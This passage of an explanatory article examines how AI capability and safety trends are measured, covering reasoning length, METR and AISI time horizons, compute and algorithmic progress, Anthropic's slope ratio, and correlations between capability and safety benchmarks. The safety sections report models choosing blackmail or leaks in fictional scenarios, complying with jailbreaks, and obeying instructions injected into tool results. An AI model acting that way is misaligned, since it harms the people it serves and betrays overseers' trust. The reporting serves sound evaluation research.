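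For the 1.5B model, the changes over the four intervals were +3.6, +2.1, +3.5 and −0.7, for a total of +8.5. This total combines different groups of chains, because each interval includes only the chains that last until its end. The final change is too close to zero to show a decline, but the benefit of continuing to reason may have run out by then.

### Losing a correct answer

Accuracy can improve on average even when some chains lose a correct answer, so Zhou and colleagues measured those losses separately. They selected 379 points where the 1.5B model first had a correct answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the original chain ended, and generated four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2).

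All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems produced most of the losses. The figure of 3.6 covers only chains that already held a correct answer, so it includes losses but no gains. The net effect of longer reasoning would also include chains that hold a wrong answer, which can only gain from continuing.

The best time to stop a model's reasoning depends on two probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues call the commitment and the verdict. The commitment is the chance that the model would be right if it answered now, and the verdict is the chance that it will be right if it continues to the end. Stopping raises expected accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict, and the expected gain is the difference between them. For example, if two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have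 a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first and lowers it by the same amount on the second.

Many stopping methods forecast only the verdict. A perfect forecast would have no predictable trend, because it already accounts for everything the model is likely to do next. For example, a 50% forecast might rise to 80% or fall to 20% with equal probability, which still averages 50%. This is true whether further reasoning helps or hurts, so a steady forecast is no evidence that continuing is harmless.

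Zhou and colleagues separated the two probabilities experimentally by inserting a false correction into 90 chains that held the right answer. The model gave the correct answer only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it continued reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction. Stopping it right after the false correction would have kept errors that it usually fixed.

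A hypothetical rule that knew the right answers and stopped each reasoning chain at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model, while using 39% fewer tokens. No practical rule in the study both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

### How far the reply reaches

Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their results also depend on forcing an answer partway through the reasoning. When they cut the reasoning short without adding the phrase that prompts a final answer, the model usually gave none. When it did answer, the forced and unforced answers were either both correct or both wrong 86% of the time.

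Their explanation accounts for part of the finding that longer answers are wrong more often. When they sorted the 1.5B model's chains by final length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens across all chains and by 2.4 points among those that ended on their own. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found a trend among complete answers, but neither figure separates the effect of longer reasoning from that of harder problems.

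Zhou and colleagues did not test the tasks that Gema and colleagues built to show harm. Chains dropping out of the average cannot explain the results on those tasks, because the controlled test includes the same questions at every budget and the natural test includes one answer to every question at each length rank. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that published declines come largely from which chains remain therefore holds only for averages over unfinished chains.

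The two papers are compatible, since Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic. One paper interrupts a chain, which leaves its earlier reasoning unchanged. The other varies the reasoning budget, which can change how the model approaches the problem from the start, as GPT-5.6-sol's searches for existing fixes illustrate. A model may therefore improve over the course of a chain without benefiting from a higher effort setting.

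Gema and colleagues' examples suggest that models abandon correct answers on the distractor tasks. In some reasoning chains, a model considers the simple answer, returns to the irrelevant details and then gets the question wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking the model for an answer every few hundred tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did in mathematics.

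## Reading capability trends over release dates and training compute

A snapshot has one release date and its weights never change afterwards, so a chart of scores against release dates contains no within-snapshot trend. If the tasks, tools and other test conditions also stay the same, the whole trend comes from models entering and leaving the panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% when the report was written. The later figure is for newer models that had replaced those of early 2024.

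Test conditions often change as well. Suppose a panel has three models, and before the second test the evaluator replaces the weakest and gives the other two better tools:

| Model | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | removed | |
| B | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| C | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| D | not in panel | 85 | |
| Average | 50 | 68.3 | +18.3 |

For a panel that stays the same size, with *n* models,

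change in average = (sum of changes in the models that stay) / *n* + (total of scores that enter − total of scores that leave) / *n*

Of the 18.3-point rise, retesting contributes (4 + 6) / 3 = 3.3 points and replacement contributes (85 − 40) / 3 = 15. Replacement is a composition effect, like the one that occurs when some reasoning chains finish early, except that replacement also adds new members. The full rise is real progress for someone who can switch to model D, but an operator who keeps model B gains 4 points.

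The 15 points also include any effect of the new tools on D's score. If D would have scored 80 with the old tools, the tools account for 5 points of the rise in the average and replacement accounts for 13.3. Only testing D with the old tools could show what it would have scored.

### Two trends inside a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluation group calculates it. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs a model about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

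log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, a model would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

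That curve shows a trend across tasks within one model. METR gets the second trend, across models, by plotting each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitting a straight line. If three models released at six-month intervals have horizons of one, two and four hours, the doubling time is six months.

Keeping the two levels apart matters because testers tend to give stronger models harder tasks. Suppose an old model with a 15-minute horizon is tested only on 15-minute tasks and succeeds on 50% of them, while a new model with a two-hour horizon is tested only on eight-hour tasks and succeeds on 20%. The raw success rate has fallen even though the horizon has grown eightfold.

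A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put its horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, but a user could not predict from that figure whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour job.

### How fast horizons are doubling

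| Evaluator | Tasks and success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber, 50% and 80% | Not given | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

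The three METR figures come from one chart and differ only in their starting date, so a doubling time is hard to interpret without its starting date. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found the same pattern for offensive cyber tasks, with a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder.

The measured trend also depends on the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Although the model snapshots had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

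METR attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to chance. It ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same either way; o3's were 116 and 119 minutes. The two panels also differed because METR had left out models that were no longer available or had been far behind the frontier. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January doubling times may have changed somewhat since.

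AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK institute's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raises annual growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, and two models are too few to decide. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also recalculated METR's software trend at 80% success from late 2024 and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included.

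### Token limits and test ceilings

AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years are comparable. A fixed limit is the right way to keep a change of configuration from being mistaken for a change of model, but the slope of the trend depends on the limit chosen. Recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so raising the limit would increase their horizons most and probably make the trend across models steeper.

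AISI cannot simply remove the limit, because success rates then become too high for it to calculate a horizon. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time, or a fifth of the time, requires tasks that the model fails. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. For such models, the data provide a lower bound on the horizon but little evidence of how far above that bound it lies.

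METR has the same difficulty. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would be about level with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as both rising fast and getting harder to measure.

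Percentage scores bunch up near 100% when models approach a test's ceiling, so progress appears to slow down. The central estimate of a horizon can instead keep rising while the evidence for it gets weaker.

### Plotting only the record-setters

AISI fits its curve only to the most capable models at each date. This suits a forecast of what the best available model will be able to do, and it keeps large numbers of small, cheap models from lowering the curve. But because the best result to date can never fall, the curve would not show a decline in the typical model's capability.

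Record scores also tend to be inflated by luck. Suppose several models have exactly the same ability, and the test measures each with a normally distributed error of 3 points. The best score will be 1.7 points above their true level on average if two models are tested, and 4.6 points above it if ten are. Going from testing two such models a year to testing ten will therefore raise the record by about 3 points, even though no model has improved. This bias is small for horizons that double several times in two years, but it can matter when judging whether the last few data points bend upwards.

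The record also depends on which models are tested. METR tells readers not to treat its list as complete. As of May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's trend. A single name on the chart can also cover more than one snapshot of a model. After its first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

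### Training compute and model families

Release date stands in for everything that developers change over time, including training compute. In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws* offered an early way to handle compute across many developers' models. It combines each model's benchmark results into a few capability scores and gives each family its own straight line from compute to capability:

capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

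The slope θ_f is how much family *f*'s capability rises with extra compute, and ν_f sets the family's starting level. A second equation, an S-shaped curve common to all families, converts capability into a success rate on the task of interest. Families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but models of equal capability should do about equally well on the task, so models from different families can contribute to a single forecast.

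Without a separate baseline for each model family, a trend line can overstate the effect of compute. In an invented example, an older family scores 40 with 10²³ operations of training compute and 50 with 10²⁴, while a newer one scores 60 with 10²⁴ and 70 with 10²⁵. Within each family, ten times the compute adds 10 points. A line fitted to all four models rises by 15 points for the same increase, because the newer family uses more compute and also scores higher with the same amount. A developer who used that line to plan a run with ten times the compute on the old recipe would expect a gain of 15 points but get only 10.

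Model families differ partly because they were released in different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to match the previous year's capability. A snapshot doesn't become more efficient after its release, so this too is a trend across models.

Suppose that compute for leading models also grows fourfold a year and that capability rises with the logarithm of compute times efficiency. That product then grows by 1.38 powers of ten each year, 0.60 from compute and 0.78 from algorithms. A chart of capability against compute alone plots the gain from all 1.38 against only the 0.60 from compute, so its pooled slope is 2.3 times the effect of compute with the algorithms held fixed. If compute grew only twofold a year, the slope would be 3.6 times that effect,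 and still slower growth would inflate it further.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Such overestimates make algorithms look less important than they are. If outsiders estimate a new model's compute at three times the true figure but estimate older models' compute correctly, they will understate the gain in efficiency by a factor of three. Kaplan's account agrees with Ho and colleagues on the importance of algorithms, but it comes from inside one company and does not give a rate to compare with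 their sixfold figure.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers need it to test the ideas that later appear as algorithmic progress. These charts leave out those experiments because they plot only the compute used in the final training run.

OpenAI has published a series of perplexity scores for its own models, measured after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the series helps separate gains in pretraining from gains in later stages. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began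 to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexities are hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data. A change in how OpenAI splits text may also affect part of the series.

### Anthropic's slope against its own past

Anthropic uses a trend within one developer to help make a safety decision. Its policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic checks this partly by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a slope ratio for this purpose in the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos Preview.

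The ratio rests on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' method. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Models can then be compared even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For the trend it keeps only its own models, takes each one's best configuration and drops any that did not set a company record. It then fits one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it:

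slope ratio = index points gained per year after the breakpoint / index points gained per year before it

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint. A single jump would produce a range that wide. Suppose a developer gains 10 points a year and its newest model adds a one-off 5 points. Over the last 12 months, progress is 15 points a year, so the ratio is 1.5. Over the last three months, the gain is 7.5 points, or 30 points a year, so the ratio is 3.

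More releases should eventually distinguish a jump from a lasting change of slope. If one developer jumps 5 points and then continues at its old pace of 10 points a year, while another doubles its pace from 10 to 20 points a year, both will have gained 10 points after six months. After a year, they will have gained 15 and 20 points respectively. Anthropic's interpretation changed as it released more models. The later card for Mythos 5.1 describes a one-time upward shift, after which progress continued at its old rate. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic favors a change of slope. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card as estimating the new pace at 1.88 times the old, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits reached 2 or more.

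That interval is probably too narrow. In the earlier cards, each refit uses a random 80% of the benchmarks, which tests how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. It does not account for the uncertainty from fitting the slope to only a handful of record-setting models.

A model's score on the index can also change when the model has not, because Anthropic refits the whole index as it adds results. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in its own card, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, and 160.73 in the Mythos 5.1 card. That drop of about 1.4 points is slightly larger than Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 in the later card. Scores from different editions of the index therefore don't belong in the same trend.

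Limiting the trend to one company does not remove changes in the mix of models either. The Mythos models belong to a different line from the Opus models that set Anthropic's earlier records. Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much, so it may be about five times the size. If so, part of the bend could come from Anthropic's decision to build a bigger model, a step it cannot repeat every few months.

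Even a well-measured slope does not show what caused it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded from interviews with its researchers that people had made the advances responsible for the slope without much help from AI. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz quotes the underlying estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and Chan and Huamani report that it confidently excluded faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR could draw these conclusions because it had compute records, staff surveys and interviews, none of which appear on the index. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what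 it had observed.

### Forecasting from the frontier or from one developer

The pooled frontier tracks the best model at each date, whichever company made it. A government that wants to know when some model will be able to carry out a given cyberattack needs this trend, because who built the model matters little to the victim. The frontier also has a longer record and depends less on any one company's results. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, and that Anthropic had not led since 2024. A company that has been behind can improve quickly by catching up, as Todd suggested of Anthropic. Its own trend can then appear to accelerate even if the frontier rises only slightly, as it did here by one point.

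The frontier has also accelerated, but at a different time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also compared four measures, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and linked it to reasoning models. Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 compares the past year with a period that already includes much of this faster growth, so the two near-doublings refer to different accelerations.

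Pooled forecasts go wrong when the pace changes. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's long-run trend from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and got a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, which she raised to 24 in case the recent, faster pace continued. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, more than one doubling in two and a half months, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate has a wide interval, so it is weak evidence on its own, but later results from AISI support the same conclusion.

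Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods against past results. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into the score. The second kind resembles the approach of *Observational Scaling Laws* and lets forecasters use a long record of general capability when the benchmark of interest is new.

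Tracking a single developer's models is useful for questions about that developer, such as whether its next model will cross a threshold in its safety policy or how soon a customer should expect an upgrade. Methods and data change less between one developer's releases than between companies, and an auditor with access can include unreleased models and look for causes. However, the sample is very small, and the results often come from benchmarks that the developer chose.

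Neither trend guarantees similar progress on ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, and finds that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR limits its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Forecasting messier work requires a series of results on that work, from the frontier or a single developer, rather than a longer series on clean tasks.

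When both kinds of trend are available for the relevant tasks, the frontier trend is the better default for forecasting when some model will have a capability, with a faster scenario if the leading developer's own trend is steeper. The size of a sudden lead also depends on the field. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A forecaster of cyber risk who waited to learn whether Anthropic's general index showed a jump or a new slope would have missed this existing lead.

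## Checking whether safety improves with capability

To find out whether greater capability brings greater safety, researchers often correlate safety scores with capability scores across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. This is easy to do, even by accident, when a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

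Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The capability score is the first principal component of these results, which is the weighted sum that varies most between models. It captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

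| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
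| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and look for safety properties for which that correlation is low.

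One of the paper's examples is the Brier score, a common measure of calibration that can work within a model but mislead between models. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and lower Brier scores are better. The score equals the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is just as well calibrated but scores 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score therefore mostly tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. It is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model if neither changes the model's accuracy.

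### Safety gained through capability

An improvement that comes with capability can still make a model safer. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users benefit whether the cause was safety research or a larger training run.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this. Their summary of the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), advises safety researchers to leave such problems to capability researchers and work on the ones that larger models will still have. It adds that training would ideally tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The essay *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that safety methods should work better as computing power grows. One of its examples is a method that improves safety by having the model reason more before it answers.

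The correlation between a safety score and capability is most useful for judging whether the score would have risen without any safety work. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how safe it is, whatever the reason. Holding capability fixed could hide part of a safety improvement, because greater capability may be part of what made the model safer.

However, the correlation is a weak basis for predicting the next model's safety. More capable models may also have received more safety training, the confounder discussed earlier, and the relationship can change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* observes that truthfulness seemed to correlate less with scale among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy will also become more correlated with scale as models improve. Higher scores on some safety benchmarks do not guarantee lower overall risk, since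 more capable models have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

### From 21 models to 40

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the relationship in more recent models, starting with up to 22 released by nine developers in 2024–25. Their capability score was the average of standardised results on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond. They compared this score with three outcomes and later added newer models for two of those outcomes.

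| Outcome | Test | Correlation with capability, first panel | Correlation with capability, larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 40 retail tasks with a simulated customer | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding harmful acts | 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 50 forbidden requests, each in three jailbreak templates | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

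In the first panel, more capable models completed more tasks but tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with task completion was 1.00 higher than its correlation with avoiding these harms (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). The difference remained large whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out.

The evidence that capability makes harmful acts more likely is much weaker. The interval for the −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and that for the −0.16 from −0.54 to +0.22. The estimated change between the panels is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data do not show that the relationship changed. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07; it was +0.54 in the first batch of six and +0.01 in the second batch of 13.

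A different mix of developers does not explain the weaker correlation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, matching the original mix of developers, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, or the first result may have been partly luck. The larger panel can't separate these explanations because it includes the original 21 models, whose striking result led to the follow-up.

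The same study also found a more misleading correlation in a small sample of models. Across seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, about as many as chance would produce for two unrelated scores.

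The nine models in *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses, also show a negative correlation (−0.35) between safety and general capability. With so few models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.82 to +0.41. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend to choose unsafe actions, reports a correlation of only about +0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat models.

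Part of the disagreement arises because benchmarks measure safety differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and compared how those assigned to the same concept ranked models. The rankings agreed consistently for capability concepts but not for safety ones. One safety concept can cover several kinds of behaviour, so safety benchmarks can disagree even if they are well made.

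### How scoring creates or hides the trend

Even within one benchmark, the scoring rule can decide whether safety appears to track capability. R-Judge, one of the four safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. In the benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that calls everything unsafe catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is

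2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but the share of safe records that models labelled correctly correlated with it at only +0.16. The same answers can therefore support the claim that safety follows general knowledge closely or barely at all, depending on the metric.

Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm gives a higher safety score when an agent completes less of a harmful task, whether it refused or couldn't do it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the comparison, at 0.89. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model.

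InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the results of their tools, leaves invalid responses out of its scores. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models tended to give more valid responses (a correlation of +0.55), so how invalid responses are scored can change the apparent relationship between safety and capability.

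Wang and colleagues also checked whether the safety benchmarks predicted the three outcomes after adjusting for capability. They ranked the models on the benchmark, the outcome and capability, used linear regression to remove the part of the benchmark and outcome rankings that capability predicted, and correlated what remained. None of the three benchmarks with enough models had a detectable relationship with task success. With 18 models, the method could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so there could still be moderate relationships.

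The strongest result was the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The correlation also depends on how two models with no usable AgentHarm result would have scored. If both had scored 0.90, it would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

### Correlations within developers

The larger panel had at least four models from each of six developers, so Wang and colleagues could calculate the correlation between capability and safety separately for each developer.

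| Developer | Avoiding harmful acts | Resisting jailbreaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The averages are close to the pooled figures of −0.16 and +0.34, so pooling does not reverse the trends here. But the averages don't describe any of the developers well. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable models tended to be safer on both measures, while at Meta, Google and Mistral they tended to be less safe on both.

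The individual correlations are also very uncertain. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated scores would produce a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in 12. With three developers that each have four models, the chance that at least one would show a perfect correlation is about 23%. Anthropic's models were nearly all close to the top of the safety scale, where small differences determine the ranking.

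Differences between developers were easier to see. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but avoided harmful acts in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding harmful acts and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. These figures cover seven developers with at least three models each. They do not show which developer practices caused the differences, and MMLU and GPQA may miss kinds of capability that matter for safety.

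A within-model correlation requires one model to be more capable in some conditions than in others. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used languages for this, testing ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where the model answered more general-knowledge questions correctly, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, it was −0.03. If a model knew more in a language than its own average and that language's average would suggest, it was no better at resisting attacks in that language. The pooled trend therefore came from differences between models and between languages. (The safety tests were specific to countries, so some of the differences between languages may really be differences between countries.)

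### Larger models and newer versions

A developer's models differ in both size and generation, and the correlations within developers mix the two. *HEARSAYBENCH*, published in October 2026, includes examples of both. It tests advice to people whose legal or social position rules out the obvious solution, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. Its "Capability" score, a term from the economist Amartya Sen, measures whether the person could act on the advice, not the model's general ability. The safety score measures whether following the advice could cause physical or social harm. Both scores run from 1 to 5.

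Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is +0.87, and a straight line through the results rises by 0.47 safety points for each Capability point. Comparisons between related models fall short of that line:

| Comparison | Change in Capability | Safety change predicted by the pooled line | Actual safety change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
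| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.67 | +0.49 |

The pooled line is steep mainly because four weak models score about 2 on safety, while the other 11 score between 2.56 and 3.08. Without those four, the rank correlation is +0.68, and among the eight models with the highest Capability scores it is only +0.16. The top of the range therefore deserves more weight than the overall trend in forecasts of the next frontier model.

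GPT-6.1 Sol shows the only clear safety improvement in the table. Its score for physical harm rose by 0.75 over GPT-5.5, but its score for social harm rose by only 0.23. The changes for Claude and Gemini are close to zero on a five-point scale, and differences that small are less reliable because a single AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded all the answers, including its own.

*LPS-Bench*, from February 2026, reports more favourable results for new versions. As described earlier, the pooled trend across its 13 models was positive, so models that followed instructions better also tended to act more safely. The table below gives the share of runs that were safe from start to finish, excluding runs without a clear verdict. Some requests came from ordinary users who were vague or mistaken, and others from malicious users.

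| Comparison | What changed | Safe with ordinary users | Safe with malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Version | 38.3% to 50.0% | 31.4% to 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Version | 27.6% to 55.4% | 9.0% to 66.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet | Version | 30.9% to 35.3% | 39.0% to 69.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Version | 35.3% to 58.6% | 69.5% to 95.8% |
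| DeepSeek-V3.1 to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Version | 23.9% to 27.2% | 4.6% to 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B | Size | 4.0% to 4.5% | 2.8% to 5.1% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B | Size | 7.9% to 9.9% | 3.7% to 3.6% |

Every new version improved on both averages, so the within-line trends agree with the pooled one. But across the five version changes and nine risk types, the safe rate rose in only 36 of 45 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. For example, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 at noticing when following an instruction literally would defeat the user's purpose. Its safe rate on those tasks fell from 50% to 27%.

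Larger models of the same generation were barely safer than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, yet both were unsafe in about 95% or more of runs. This suggests that the large gains between versions came more from changes in training, probably safety training, than from capability. The evidence is limited because the size comparisons come from different developers than the version comparisons, and the Llama and Qwen models may have been too weak for any benefit to appear.

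### Cheating on cyber tests

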